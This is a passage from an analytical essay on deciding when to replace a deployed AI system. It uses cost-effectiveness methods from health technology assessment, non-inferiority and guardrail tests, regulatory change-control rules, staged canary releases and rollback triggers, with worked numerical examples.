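Approval would also commit £170 million to machines, 19% of the total cost, and the health gained from treating a patient takes 14 years to offset the cost of the treatment. Because angina is a chronic condition, most patients could still have the treatment later if research supported it. The table compares each option with rejecting EECP outright, measured in years of good health.

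| Decision | Research reports after 3 years | Research reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, with no research | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approve with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |

Restricting EECP to research is the best option in both columns, even if the same research could take place after approval. Approving first would mean buying machines and treating patients before anyone knew whether the treatment was worth it. Claxton and colleagues estimate that the research would cost £1.5 million to £10 million, equivalent to at most 500 years of good health.

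#### A treatment that can't wait

The conclusion was different for clopidogrel, a drug for acute coronary syndromes, because patients with an acute condition can't come back for treatment in three years. Using the drug only in research would be better than approval if the results arrived within three years, but worse if they took four, or if the research took one year but had only a 50% chance of being completed. Claxton and colleagues thought such fast and reliable results were unlikely, so they favoured approval.

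A health service that accounts for uncertainty and unrecoverable costs should often approve a treatment only at a price below the one at which the treatment is just cost-effective. If the treatment may do serious harm, it may not be worth approving even if it is free. In the 12-month example, a developer who wanted the team to switch at once would have to offer a discount of more than 2.2 units.

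### The checklist applied to an AI system

Suppose the company with the customer-service models would spend $50,000 to switch and $30,000 to go back. It receives 100,000 questions a month, will use its next model for ten months, and values a correct answer at $5. The candidate's average lead of 2.0 points is then worth $100,000, or $50,000 after the switching cost, so the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the second is also yes, because the $80,000 at risk from switching and going back exceeds the expected gain of $50,000.

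The value of more research depends on what the company still doesn't know. If the only doubt is sampling error, with a standard deviation of 1.55 points, waiting a month for a perfect test is worth about $52,300, while switching now with the option to go back after a month is worth about $51,200. A real test would remove only part of the uncertainty and would cost money, so in this case the company should switch now.

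The answer changes if performance in use may differ from performance in tests, which raises the standard deviation to 3.38 points. Switching now and going back if the results are poor is then worth about $68,600. Knowing the true lead in advance would be worth about $82,800, but testing on more questions from the old records can't reveal it. This is the case in which research isn't possible without approval, so the company should deploy the candidate, perhaps to only some customers at first.

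Switching is worth more when the team is less certain, because the company can keep a candidate that turns out surprisingly good and drop one that turns out surprisingly bad. If the company couldn't switch back, switching would be worth $50,000 at either level of uncertainty.

A company that approves a system "subject to review" has to carry out the review. Claxton and colleagues report that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers do the research they had promised. Without that research, NICE has the same evidence as before and no good reason to take the treatment away from patients. A manager who deploys a candidate without arranging to measure its results will be in the same position after a month.

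### What is hard to undo

Both costs in the rule depend on what the switch changes. Some changes are easy to reverse at a price, but others are permanent.

When a company replaces an AI system, staff have to update the software connected to it and may have to redo months of work on the instructions they wrote for it. Digalakis and colleagues include integration and disruption to operations in their one-time cost of switching. Going back to the old system is cheap if its connections still work, but if engineers have removed them, the company has to pay for the integration again.

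Training staff takes time, and people often work less well while they learn a new system. Claxton and colleagues count both as costs that a health service can't recover. Reversal also becomes more expensive over time, because employees hired after the switch will never have used the old system.

Customers learn how to phrase questions so an assistant understands them, and some grow fond of its manner. They may resent losing the old system. After a few months, other customers may resent losing the new one, so a team that plans to switch back if the results are poor should set an early date for the decision.

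A company that rents a model can return to it only while the provider still offers it. If the provider retires the incumbent just after the switch, the value of switching now in the 12-month example falls from 16.4 to 5.2, unless a third system is a good substitute. The team should find out the retirement date before relying on being able to go back. If the provider will retire the incumbent soon anyway, the team should compare the candidate with the other systems it could buy instead of with the incumbent.

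Going back to the old system doesn't undo harm the new one has already done, such as revealing a customer's details to a stranger or giving bad advice that lost someone money. The reversal cost should include this harm unless the monthly loss already does. If a bad candidate would do 10 units of lasting harm in its first month, the value of switching now falls to 12.4, while waiting for the test is still worth 18.6.

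A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies. Suppose a developer is replacing one published model with another, and the gains last 12 months. If the new model turns out to be harmful, people will go on misusing it for three years, causing a loss of 3 units a month. The expected value of publishing now is −23.6 units. Testing for a month first raises it to 18.6, provided the test would reveal the harm.

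A team can use the same categories to decide how much evidence to require. It might require little more than a favourable average for a hosted model that answers through a standard interface, if the incumbent is still available. It would require much stronger evidence for a published model with the same test results.

### When the candidate is still improving

Waiting can also improve the candidate, as in the framework of Digalakis and colleagues. The candidate's lead usually rises quickly at first as its training data grow, then levels off, while the time left to benefit from it shrinks.

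Suppose the new model's lead after t months of data is 3 − 6/t units a month, and the organisation will use the model it deploys until month 24. The total gain from switching at month t is

(24 − t) × (3 − 6/t)

which is highest at month 7, at about 36.4 units. The switching cost doesn't change this date. A cost of 10 or 30 units would reduce the total by the same amount whenever the organisation switched, and a cost above 36.4 would mean that it should not switch at all. Digalakis and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the speed of learning determines when to switch and the costs determine whether to switch.

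In the 12-month example, by contrast, costs did affect the timing. The difference is that Digalakis and colleagues derive their result for a decision maker who knows in advance how the lead will develop. That decision maker will pay the switching cost sooner or later, or never, and saves nothing by waiting. A team that is unsure may save the whole cost by finding out that it should not switch. (Costs also affect the timing in their model if future money is worth less than present money.)

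Organisations don't know the learning curve, so Digalakis and colleagues tested several practical rules on 705,302 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The incumbent used seven facts about each loan and borrower, and the new model used 29. The organisation reviewed the new model up to eight times, as its data grew from 500 loans to 127,500.

The best time to switch depended on the type of model. For logistic regression, a simple method that learned quickly, it was around the fourth review, after 7,500 loans. For LightGBM, a more complex method with lower training costs in the experiment, it was around the sixth, after 31,500 loans. A single evaluation at the fourth review worked well for logistic regression but much less well for LightGBM. A rule based only on current performance sometimes discarded a good model after a few noisy early results. The most reliable rule extrapolated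 from the recent rate of improvement, with an allowance for noise, and came close to the best possible result with both methods.

These experiments are useful evidence on when to review a new model, but less useful on costly switches. The main scenarios set the switching cost to zero, and the organisation can't return to its old model after switching or reconsider a model it has rejected. A company can usually reconsider a commercial model it turned down, so it has less reason to fear rejecting one too early.

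### Rapid succession of models

A company that buys its models may face a similar choice, because a better model may be only months away. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). At that rate of doubling, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

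Progress may also be speeding up. METR, which developed the time horizon measure, assessed this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

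A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean better answers about customers' accounts. But if new models arrive quickly, there is less time to recover the cost of adopting each one. The table repeats the 12-month example with shorter periods of use.

| Months until the next replacement | Switch now | Test for a month first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
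| 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

With three months of use, switching now is barely better than keeping the incumbent. With two months, switching now is worse, and even a perfect test adds only 0.6.

A team that always skips the present candidate to wait for the next one will never switch, because the same argument for waiting applies to every release. Suppose a new model comes out every three months, starting today, and each is better than the one before by 1 unit a month. A company that keeps its present model all year loses 1 unit a month in the first quarter, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and 4 in the fourth, for a total of 30 units. If each switch loses 2 units, a company that adopts all four releases loses only 8.

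If each switch costs 4 units, adopting every release costs 16. Adopting every second release costs 14: 8 for the two switches and 6 for the months spent one release behind. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to skip some releases when switching is expensive, but a poor reason to stop upgrading. It also makes reducing the switching cost more valuable, because the company switches more often.

Test results also have to arrive while there is still time to use them. Claxton and colleagues considered a case in which a new technology made EECP obsolete after five years. A study with one year of patient follow-up would then be worth its cost only if it reported within four years. A company that expects to replace its model in four months has to finish testing within weeks, or test something that will still matter for the next model, such as whether its automatic grader is reliable.

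### Harm from waiting

Delay can do permanent harm, so option value does not always favor the incumbent. Claxton and colleagues warn that some patients may die before the research ends, and that others may become too ill to benefit as much from the treatment. If researchers took seven years to report on clopidogrel, restricting the drug to research would result in 4,700 fewer years of good health than approving it. The OECD likewise points out in its account of cost–benefit analysis that lost benefits can be as irreversible as costs.

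The rule for the 12-month example already includes the ordinary cost of delay, because it counts the first month's expected gain. It leaves out any damage that continues after the month is over. Suppose the incumbent has a security flaw that the candidate may fix, or gives medical advice that the candidate may improve. Let h be the lasting harm from one more month with the incumbent if the candidate is better. The team should then switch now if

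first month's expected gain + P(better) × h > P(worse) × (switching cost + reversal cost)

With the figures above, switching now is the better plan once h exceeds about 3.7 units.

Keeping the incumbent sometimes closes off options. If the company has to renew the incumbent's contract for a year or let it lapse, renewing commits the company for 12 months whatever it learns. If the company could switch and still return to the incumbent after a month, at a cost of 5, switching would be worth 16.4 and would leave more choices open than renewing.

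The people who lose from a delay may also differ from those who gain. In the York framework, patients who go without a treatment during research lose out so that later patients get a better decision. Claxton and colleagues argue that NICE should give both groups weight, since it already disregards whether anyone can identify the patients who benefit. A customer who gets a wrong answer from the incumbent system this month may never contact the company again, in which case a better-informed choice next month won't help her.

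## Rules that require the new system to be no worse

Many organisations switch only if tests show that the candidate is not worse than the incumbent by more than a margin set in advance. They use this rule instead of choosing by expected loss. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it mostly for treatments with some other advantage, such as a pill that could replace an injection. Patients may well prefer the pill even if it is slightly less effective.

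### A non-inferiority test of the company's two models

The team first sets the margin, which is the largest drop in accuracy it would tolerate. It then calculates a one-sided 95% lower bound for the candidate's lead:

lower bound = measured lead − 1.645 × standard error

In the paired test of 1,000 questions, the lower bound is 2.0 − 1.645 × 1.55, or about −0.55 points. The candidate therefore passes if the margin is 1 point and narrowly fails if it is 0.5 points. The test requires a 95% probability that the candidate is within the margin. With a flat prior, that probability is 97.4% for the 1-point margin and 94.7% for the 0.5-point margin.

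The choice of margin therefore matters, and it can't be derived from the test results. Suppose the candidate costs 5 cents less per question and a correct answer is worth $5. The company would break even if the candidate were 1 percentage point less accurate, so a margin of 1 point makes sense. Accepting any drop is harder to justify if the candidate has no such advantage. Teams usually allow one anyway, because with a margin of zero, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only 5% of the time, however large the test.

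The same rule can be written as a minimum for the measured lead. The table assumes that the two models disagree on 24% of questions, as they did in the paired test.

| Test questions | Lead needed with a margin of 1 point | Lead needed with a margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.55 | +2.05 |
| 6,500 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 26,000 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

A risk-neutral team with a flat prior would switch whenever the candidate scored higher than the incumbent. The non-inferiority rule is stricter than that on small tests and more lenient on large ones, where it can approve candidates that are almost certainly worse. On 1,000 questions with a margin of 1 point, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent has a 16% chance of passing. The team would need about 15,000 questions to raise that chance to 80%, or 59,000 if the margin were half a point.

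### Guardrail metrics

Teams that run A/B tests often apply a non-inferiority test to several measures at once. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule Spotify uses. A team releases a change only if

1. at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better;
2. every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, passes a non-inferiority test;
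3. no metric is significantly worse, including extra ones such as the share of users whose app crashes;
4. no check on the experiment itself fails, such as a check that the two groups have the planned sizes.

The third condition partly makes up for margins that are too wide. If the company's candidate were half a point behind on 100,000 questions, it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, but Spotify's rule would block it because it would also be significantly worse.

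Adding a guardrail can't make a useless change more likely to pass, so the guardrail tests don't need a stricter significance level. But each added guardrail makes a good change more likely to be blocked. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by making the experiment larger. With ten guardrails and one success metric, each test needs about 98% power for the whole decision to have 80% power.

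The simulated changes really improved all five success metrics and did not harm any of the five guardrails. When the metrics were independent and the experimenters corrected only for false positives, as is usual, the rule released 32% of these changes. With larger experiments, it released 86%.

Schultzberg and colleagues considered two alternatives to this rule: decision theory and a single combined measure of success. They think decision theory is too hard for most experimenters, and a company with many independent teams can't give each one an expert. A single measure would avoid conflicting results, but agreeing on one takes long research and strong alignment within a company. Net benefit is such a measure, so the same objection applies to it. A team that manages one assistant should find agreement easier than a company with hundreds of features.

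They also report that experimenters hesitate to add guardrails that would need very large samples, which is a serious weakness where the worst harms are rare. Suppose the incumbent discloses a customer's details once in 10,000 answers. To show with 95% confidence that the candidate does so less than twice in 10,000, the team would need about 15,000 answers with no disclosures. A candidate as safe as the incumbent would pass that test only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the team would need about 97,000 answers and would have to allow up to 12 disclosures.

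### High-confidence policy improvement

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, developed a similar rule. Trying out a bad *policy*, or way of choosing actions, can be dangerous, so in 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed estimating a new policy's performance from records of the old one. The estimate gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would be more likely than the old one to take.

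*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes one version. The developer trains a new policy and mixes it with the old one in 11 proportions, from all new to all old. The developer calculates a lower confidence bound on each mixture's performance and picks the mixture with the highest bound. The protection this gives depends on the confidence level. The paper's comparison included confidence levels of 10% and zero, which provide little protection.

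In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a self-driving system adopts a new policy only if the lower bound on its performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. This rule treats the current policy's estimate as exact. The company's candidate answered 83% of questions correctly, with a lower bound of 81.05%, and the incumbent answered 81%, so the company would switch under this rule even with no margin. But the apparent guarantee depends on ignoring the error in the incumbent's score. When the calculation allows for error in both scores, the lower bound on the candidate's lead is −0.55 percentage points.

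Later work added a margin. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) calls a new policy an approximate safe improvement if

P(new performance ≥ old performance − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ζ is the margin and 1 − δ the confidence level. This has the same form as a non-inferiority requirement. One algorithm that meets it copies the old policy wherever the records contain fewer than a set number of examples, and changes behaviour only where there is more data. The company could do something similar by sending questions on rare topics, such as bereavement, to the incumbent and the rest to the candidate.

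### Drift under repeated replacement

Each replacement becomes the standard for the next one, so quality can fall step by step. Suppose the company tests on 100,000 questions with a margin of 1 point, and its supplier keeps offering cheaper models, each half a point worse than the last. Each model has about a 94% chance of passing. Eight such replacements would lower accuracy from 81% to 77%.

Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than 5 points below the reference version's, and at least one was higher. They compared several approval policies and ran each simulation 50 times.

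In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Both measures fell over time, although each version looked like a fair exchange. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity in each simulation. It also gives the highest average number of "bad approvals" within a 15-round window, where a bad approval is one that was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.

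| Approval policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |

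Comparing each proposal with a fixed first version prevented the steady decline. But it worked badly in the other simulation, because once the software had improved, the manufacturer could give up most of the improvement without failing a test. Only comparing each proposal with every approved version worked well in both simulations. That policy also tightened the individual tests to limit the expected number of bad approvals.

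This protection can lower sensitivity. When every proposal was about 4% better than the version in use, sensitivity over the whole run averaged 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.1% when proposals were compared only with the last version, and 79.0% when the manufacturer could release everything.

The strict policy also failed when the versions' relative performance kept changing. It ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating, because bad versions looked better at certain moments. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the earlier protections hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, so a company whose customers change what they ask can't fully rely on them.

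A company that chooses by expected loss does not deliberately accept a worse system, but quality can also drift downward over successive replacements. On a test of 1,000 questions, a candidate that is half a point worse than the incumbent still scores higher about 37% of the time, and a company with a flat prior would then switch. To detect drift, the company can keep each old model's graded answers to a fixed set of questions and compare every candidate's answers with them. This works even after a supplier has retired the old models.

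### Official rules

#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms, so manufacturers needed a separate review for each significant update. It now lets them submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without another submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version recommends the same three parts.

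The changes must be intended to "maintain or improve" the device's safety or effectiveness. This standard doesn't include a margin or probability. The manufacturer writes performance specifications into the plan and links each change to a specific test, and the FDA judges whether they are good enough. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA expects manufacturers to follow an authorised plan, and a significant departure from it will probably require a new submission.

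The FDA also uses a reference version for devices it clears through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA has authorised a plan for changes to that earlier device, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan, so a series of small updates can't gradually lower the standard. A changed version that later receives its own 510(k) clearance can serve as the comparison for other devices. The standard could therefore still drift over several clearances, but the FDA reviews each one.

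#### General-purpose models in the European Union

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models, which the Commission says are few. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it agree to release a model only if its "systemic risks", such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, are acceptable. Each provider judges this against criteria that it sets and justifies itself, not against an older model, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though the estimate may be as rough as "moderate".

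The comparison with an older model decides how much extra scrutiny the new one needs. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise than with a "safe reference model".
2. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
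3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The provider must also know enough about how the reference model works. A model that qualifies as similarly safe for a given risk doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report.

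A higher score counts against the new model here, because the benchmarks measure capabilities that could be dangerous. Minor increases are allowed if they don't materially raise the risk, but a much more capable successor usually won't qualify, however helpful it is. It is unclear from the definitions whether an exempted model can later become a reference model. If it can, small increases in risk could add up over several releases, though each model would still have to meet the provider's criteria for acceptable risk.

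The table compares the rules.

| Rule | What the candidate is compared with | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify's guardrails | The incumbent, on each metric | Margins and significance levels |
| High-confidence policy improvement | The incumbent's performance | A confidence level, and a margin in some versions |
| The strict policy of Feng and colleagues | Every approved version | Margins and a limit on expected bad approvals |
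| FDA change plans | The plan's specifications | The FDA's judgement of the plan |
| EU reduced scrutiny | A safe reference model | Judgement, plus benchmark scores that are no higher |
| EU release decision | The provider's own risk criteria | Judgement, with a safety margin |

### Advantages and weaknesses compared with expected loss

A separate limit on each harm protects people who gain nothing from a system's other improvements, and the managers don't have to agree on how much each harm counts relative to the others. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a standard for self-driving cars. For example, a fleet could cause fewer deaths overall but more among pedestrians.

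The rules also put the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, which is useful if that person is the seller. Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have sometimes made pointless modifications to protect their profits, partly because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

The main weakness of a non-inferiority rule is that it does not account for the size of the gains. Suppose the company tests an expensive new model on only 50 questions. Only the new model is right on nine of them, and only the incumbent is right on four, so the new model leads by 10 points with a standard error of about 7. The lower bound is −1.6, so the new model fails with a margin of 1 point. Another model gets the same score as the incumbent on 20,000 questions and passes, because its lower bound is −0.6. With a flat prior, keeping the incumbent has an expected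 loss of about 10 points in the first comparison and only 0.14 in the second. The rule therefore blocks a model that would probably help customers and allows one that would make almost no difference. A success metric would block the second model but would still not let the first one through.

These rules can also preserve a bad incumbent, because only the replacement has to pass the test. If a medical assistant gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases, a replacement that does so in 1% might still fail a guardrail on response time. A rule that only requires the replacement to be no worse would also accept one that gives dangerous advice just as often as the current assistant.

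### Limits on severe harms first, then expected loss

A team can combine the two approaches by setting limits for a few severe harms, ruling out every system that is too likely to exceed them, and choosing the remaining system with the smallest expected loss. The limits should be absolute where possible, so that a bad incumbent can't lower the standard. The list should be short, because a long one would rule out nearly every system, as with the ten guardrails.

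Suppose the company's managers require a 90% probability that a system discloses customers' details fewer than 3 times in 10,000 answers. They compare the incumbent with two candidates, neither of which disclosed anything in testing. The probabilities are calculated with a uniform prior.

| System | Lead in correct answers | Evidence on disclosures | Probability of meeting the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
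| Incumbent | 0 | 100 in a million answers | over 99% |
| Candidate A | +6 points | None in 1,000 answers | 26% |
| Candidate B | +2 points | None in 10,000 answers | 95% |

Candidate A is ruled out for now. Of the remaining two systems, B has a smaller expected loss than the incumbent. If the managers can agree on a severity weight, they can still include the remaining risk of disclosures in this comparison.

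Expected loss can also be used to calculate what the limit costs. If the limit rules out A and the company chooses B instead, it gives up 4 points, or $200,000 over a million questions at $5 per correct answer. A would meet the limit after about 6,700 more answers without a disclosure, which would cost about $1,700 to test. If A is as safe as the incumbent, it has a 51% chance of passing. The test is clearly worth running, but a team that looked only at the pass-or-fail result might never have considered it.

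On present evidence, A would make about 9 more disclosures than B per 10,000 answers and get 400 more questions right. Managers who weigh consequences and reject A because of the limit are therefore treating one disclosure as worse than losing about 44 correct answers. If that number seems far too high to them, the limit is probably too strict.

A limit also creates a sharp cutoff, so the managers would reject a system with an 89% probability of meeting the limit and accept one with 91%, although the two are almost equally risky. They should therefore check how the result changes with the prior. With the earlier prior worth 10,000 tasks at the incumbent's rate, A would have a 96% probability of meeting the limit after its 1,000 clean answers, and the company would choose A instead of B.

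The incumbent must also meet the limit. If it had disclosed details 500 times in a million answers, the managers would have to replace it with B, even if B were 2 points less accurate. If B failed too, they would have to deny the assistant access to customers' accounts until some system passed.

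## Replacing in stages and keeping a way back

A candidate can pass every limit, have the smallest expected loss and still turn out worse in use. The team can reduce the loss from that mistake by releasing the candidate gradually and staying ready to switch back to the incumbent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, gives a typical order of stages. The developer starts with offline tests, simulations and replays, then runs the new system beside the old one without letting it act. Next, the developer releases the new system to a small share of traffic. The developer releases it fully only after testing the monitoring and the way back to the old system.

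### Shadow running

In shadow running, the incumbent answers every customer. The candidate receives the same requests, but its answers go only into a log, so no customer sees a bad one. The company with the customer-service models would get paired results on this month's questions, including questions about new products that its old records don't cover.

Shadow mode can reveal problems that offline tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment that tested upgrades to robot software components, first in an isolated environment and then in shadow mode. Shadow mode revealed an average of 17 additional cases of drift from the system's policies and 8 of unstable retrying per run. The isolated tests never detected the retry problem, which appeared only under live timing.

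The company has to pay to run two models and to grade as much of the log as it wants to use, and it goes without the candidate's gains in the meantime. In the 12-month example, the candidate has a 60% chance of being better by 3 units a month and a 40% chance of being worse by 3. Shadow running for a month means waiting a month to switch, so it is worth at most 18.6 units, minus the cost of running the candidate.

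The log can't show how customers would react to the candidate, because each follow-up message replies to the incumbent. If the assistant can issue refunds, the candidate can only record the refunds it would have issued. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow running for high-risk uses, and limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance where a model's output directly influences what people do.

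### Release to a small share of traffic

Engineers call a release to a few users a *canary release*. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains the practice by quoting the title of an interview study, "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

Suppose the team in the 12-month example gives the candidate 10% of the traffic for a month, then either releases it fully or withdraws it, and that the switching cost of 2 units and the reversal cost of 5 are proportional to the candidate's share of traffic. If the candidate is worse, the team loses 0.3 units from the month of use, 0.2 from switching and 0.5 from reversing the switch. If it is better, the team gains 0.3 units in the first month and 33 in the other eleven, minus the full switching cost of 2.

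| Plan | If the candidate is better | If it is worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fully now, go back after a month if it is worse | 34 | −10 | 16.4 |
| Release to 10% for a month, then decide | 31.3 | −1.0 | 18.4 |
| The same, with the full switching cost at the start | 31.3 | −2.8 | 17.7 |
| The same, with both costs in full | 31.3 | −7.3 | 15.9 |
| Test for a month, then switch if it is better | 31 | 0 | 18.6 |

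The 10% release is worth almost as much as waiting for a perfect test, and it doesn't depend on an offline test being able to reveal how the candidate behaves in use. An offline test would have to be correct about 99% of the time to be the better plan.

The 10% release's advantage over a full switch depends on whether the switching costs can be split into stages. If the team must connect the whole system before serving a single customer, and disconnect all of it to go back, the 10% release is worse because it saves little and gives up most of the first month's expected gain.

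Let f be the share of traffic. If the costs scale and the release reveals the truth in a month, its value is

18.6 + f × (0.6 − 2.8) = 18.6 − 2.2f

The figures in brackets are the first month's expected gain and the expected loss from a mistaken switch. When the loss is larger, as it is here, the best release is the smallest one that still shows which system is better. When the gain is larger, the team should release the new system to everyone at once.

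A small release may take longer to show which system is better. Each extra month at a 10% share lowers the value by about 1.7 units, so a 10% release that needs three months is worth 14.9 units, less than a full switch that needs one month. If the company receives 100,000 questions a month and grades every answer, the standard error on the candidate's lead after one month is about 0.4 points with a 10% share and about 1.2 points with a 1% share.

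Switching fully with the option to go back is worth about $68,600 to the company over ten months, allowing for the gap between tests and use. Starting with a 10% release for a month is worth about $80,700 if both costs scale with the size of the release and the month's results are accurate. At the end of the month, the company should continue only if the candidate leads by more than about 0.9 points, because it still has to pay most of the switching cost. If it had to pay the full $50,000 switching cost at the start, the 10% release would be worth only about $66,200.

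#### Netflix's canary tests

Netflix gives a new version of its app to a random group of users and compares them with a group on the old version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a method for checking the results continuously without raising the rate of false alarms. In one test, the method took about 65 seconds to detect that films were taking longer to start. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from starting at all. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

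The method compares whole distributions because an average can hide harm to a few users. The average delay might stay the same while very long delays, the ones most likely to drive people away, became more common. Lindon and colleagues connect this to expected loss. If, for every length of delay, the new version exceeds it no more often than the old one does, its expected loss is the same or smaller under any loss function that never falls as delay rises. Engineers need to agree on how bad a ten-second delay is only when this condition fails, for example because the new version makes both very short and very long delays more common.

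Few companies have enough traffic to copy Netflix. Suppose the company wants 99% confidence that the share of answers slower than any given time differs by less than 2 percentage points between its two models. It would need about 92,000 observations of each model, according to the paper's formula, even if the two samples looked identical. Collecting them would take about nine months at 10,000 questions a month in each group.

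*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a much shorter test for changes to a language model's instructions, in which the team exposes 5–10% of traffic to the change for 24 to 48 hours and reverts immediately if quality or user satisfaction falls. For the company, the test would cover about 670 questions at most. That is enough to catch a broken connection or a collapse in quality, but a candidate that disclosed customers' details ten times as often as the incumbent would have an even chance of disclosing none during the test.

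#### What a small release misses

A small release also gives people little reason to adapt. People who send harmful messages on a platform may not bother to study how to get past a new filter that checks one message in ten. Once it checks every message, they will, and its lead over the old one may shrink.

Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random group, because people who sign up to try a new assistant probably differ from those who don't. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that when the data are drifting, the distribution also shifts during the comparison window. The company should therefore compare the candidate with the incumbent over the same weeks, not with the incumbent's earlier results.

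A staged release can annoy the people who have to wait. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra only to enterprise customers on its cybersecurity platform. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that the company's chief executive apologised to paying subscribers and offered them usage resets as compensation.

### A held-back group

After the full release, the team can leave a random 5% of customers on the old system for some months. Comparing the two groups can reveal slow harms, such as customers gradually checking the assistant's answers less or leaving after a run of small mistakes. The team must keep each customer on one system, because it can't measure either system's long-term effect on a customer who gets answers from both.

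The group also keeps the incumbent in working order. Engineers can't quietly remove its connections while it is still serving 5% of customers.

If the candidate really leads by 2 points, keeping 5,000 questions a month on the incumbent loses the company about 100 correct answers a month, or $500. The customers in that group bear the loss, so the team should set an end date. It should also end the experiment early if the incumbent turns out to be dangerous.

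A comparison between two groups shows only where the systems differ. If both assistants misstate the same fee, perhaps because both read it from the same outdated page, customers in the two groups will complain equally often. The team therefore also needs to check answers for accuracy, for example by having staff verify a sample. Comparisons can also miss harm that spreads from one group to the other. For example, the candidate may disclose private information about a customer whose own questions go to the incumbent.

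### Rollback triggers

Before release, the team writes a rollback trigger, which is a rule for withdrawing the candidate. OpenAI used automated monitoring this way in June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deployment because the monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of answers.

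For ordinary quality, the team can derive the trigger from expected loss. Suppose it has switched fully and expects to learn nothing more. It should go back if

monthly difference × (P(worse) − P(better)) × months left > reversal cost

In the 12-month example, the monthly difference is 3 and going back adds a loss of 5. With 11 months left, the team should go back if the candidate is more than 58% likely to be worse. With two months left, the threshold rises to 92%. With one month left, the team should keep the candidate, because going back would lose more than it could save.

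For rare severe harms, the trigger needs to be a count of incidents instead. The table gives the chance that the candidate sets off a trigger in a month when it handles 10% of the company's traffic, which is 10,000 answers. The incumbent discloses a customer's details about once in 10,000 answers.

| Go back after | Candidate as safe as the incumbent | Three times as dangerous | Ten times as dangerous |
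|---|---|---|---|
| 1 disclosure | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 2 disclosures | 26% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 4 disclosures | 2% | 35% | 99% |

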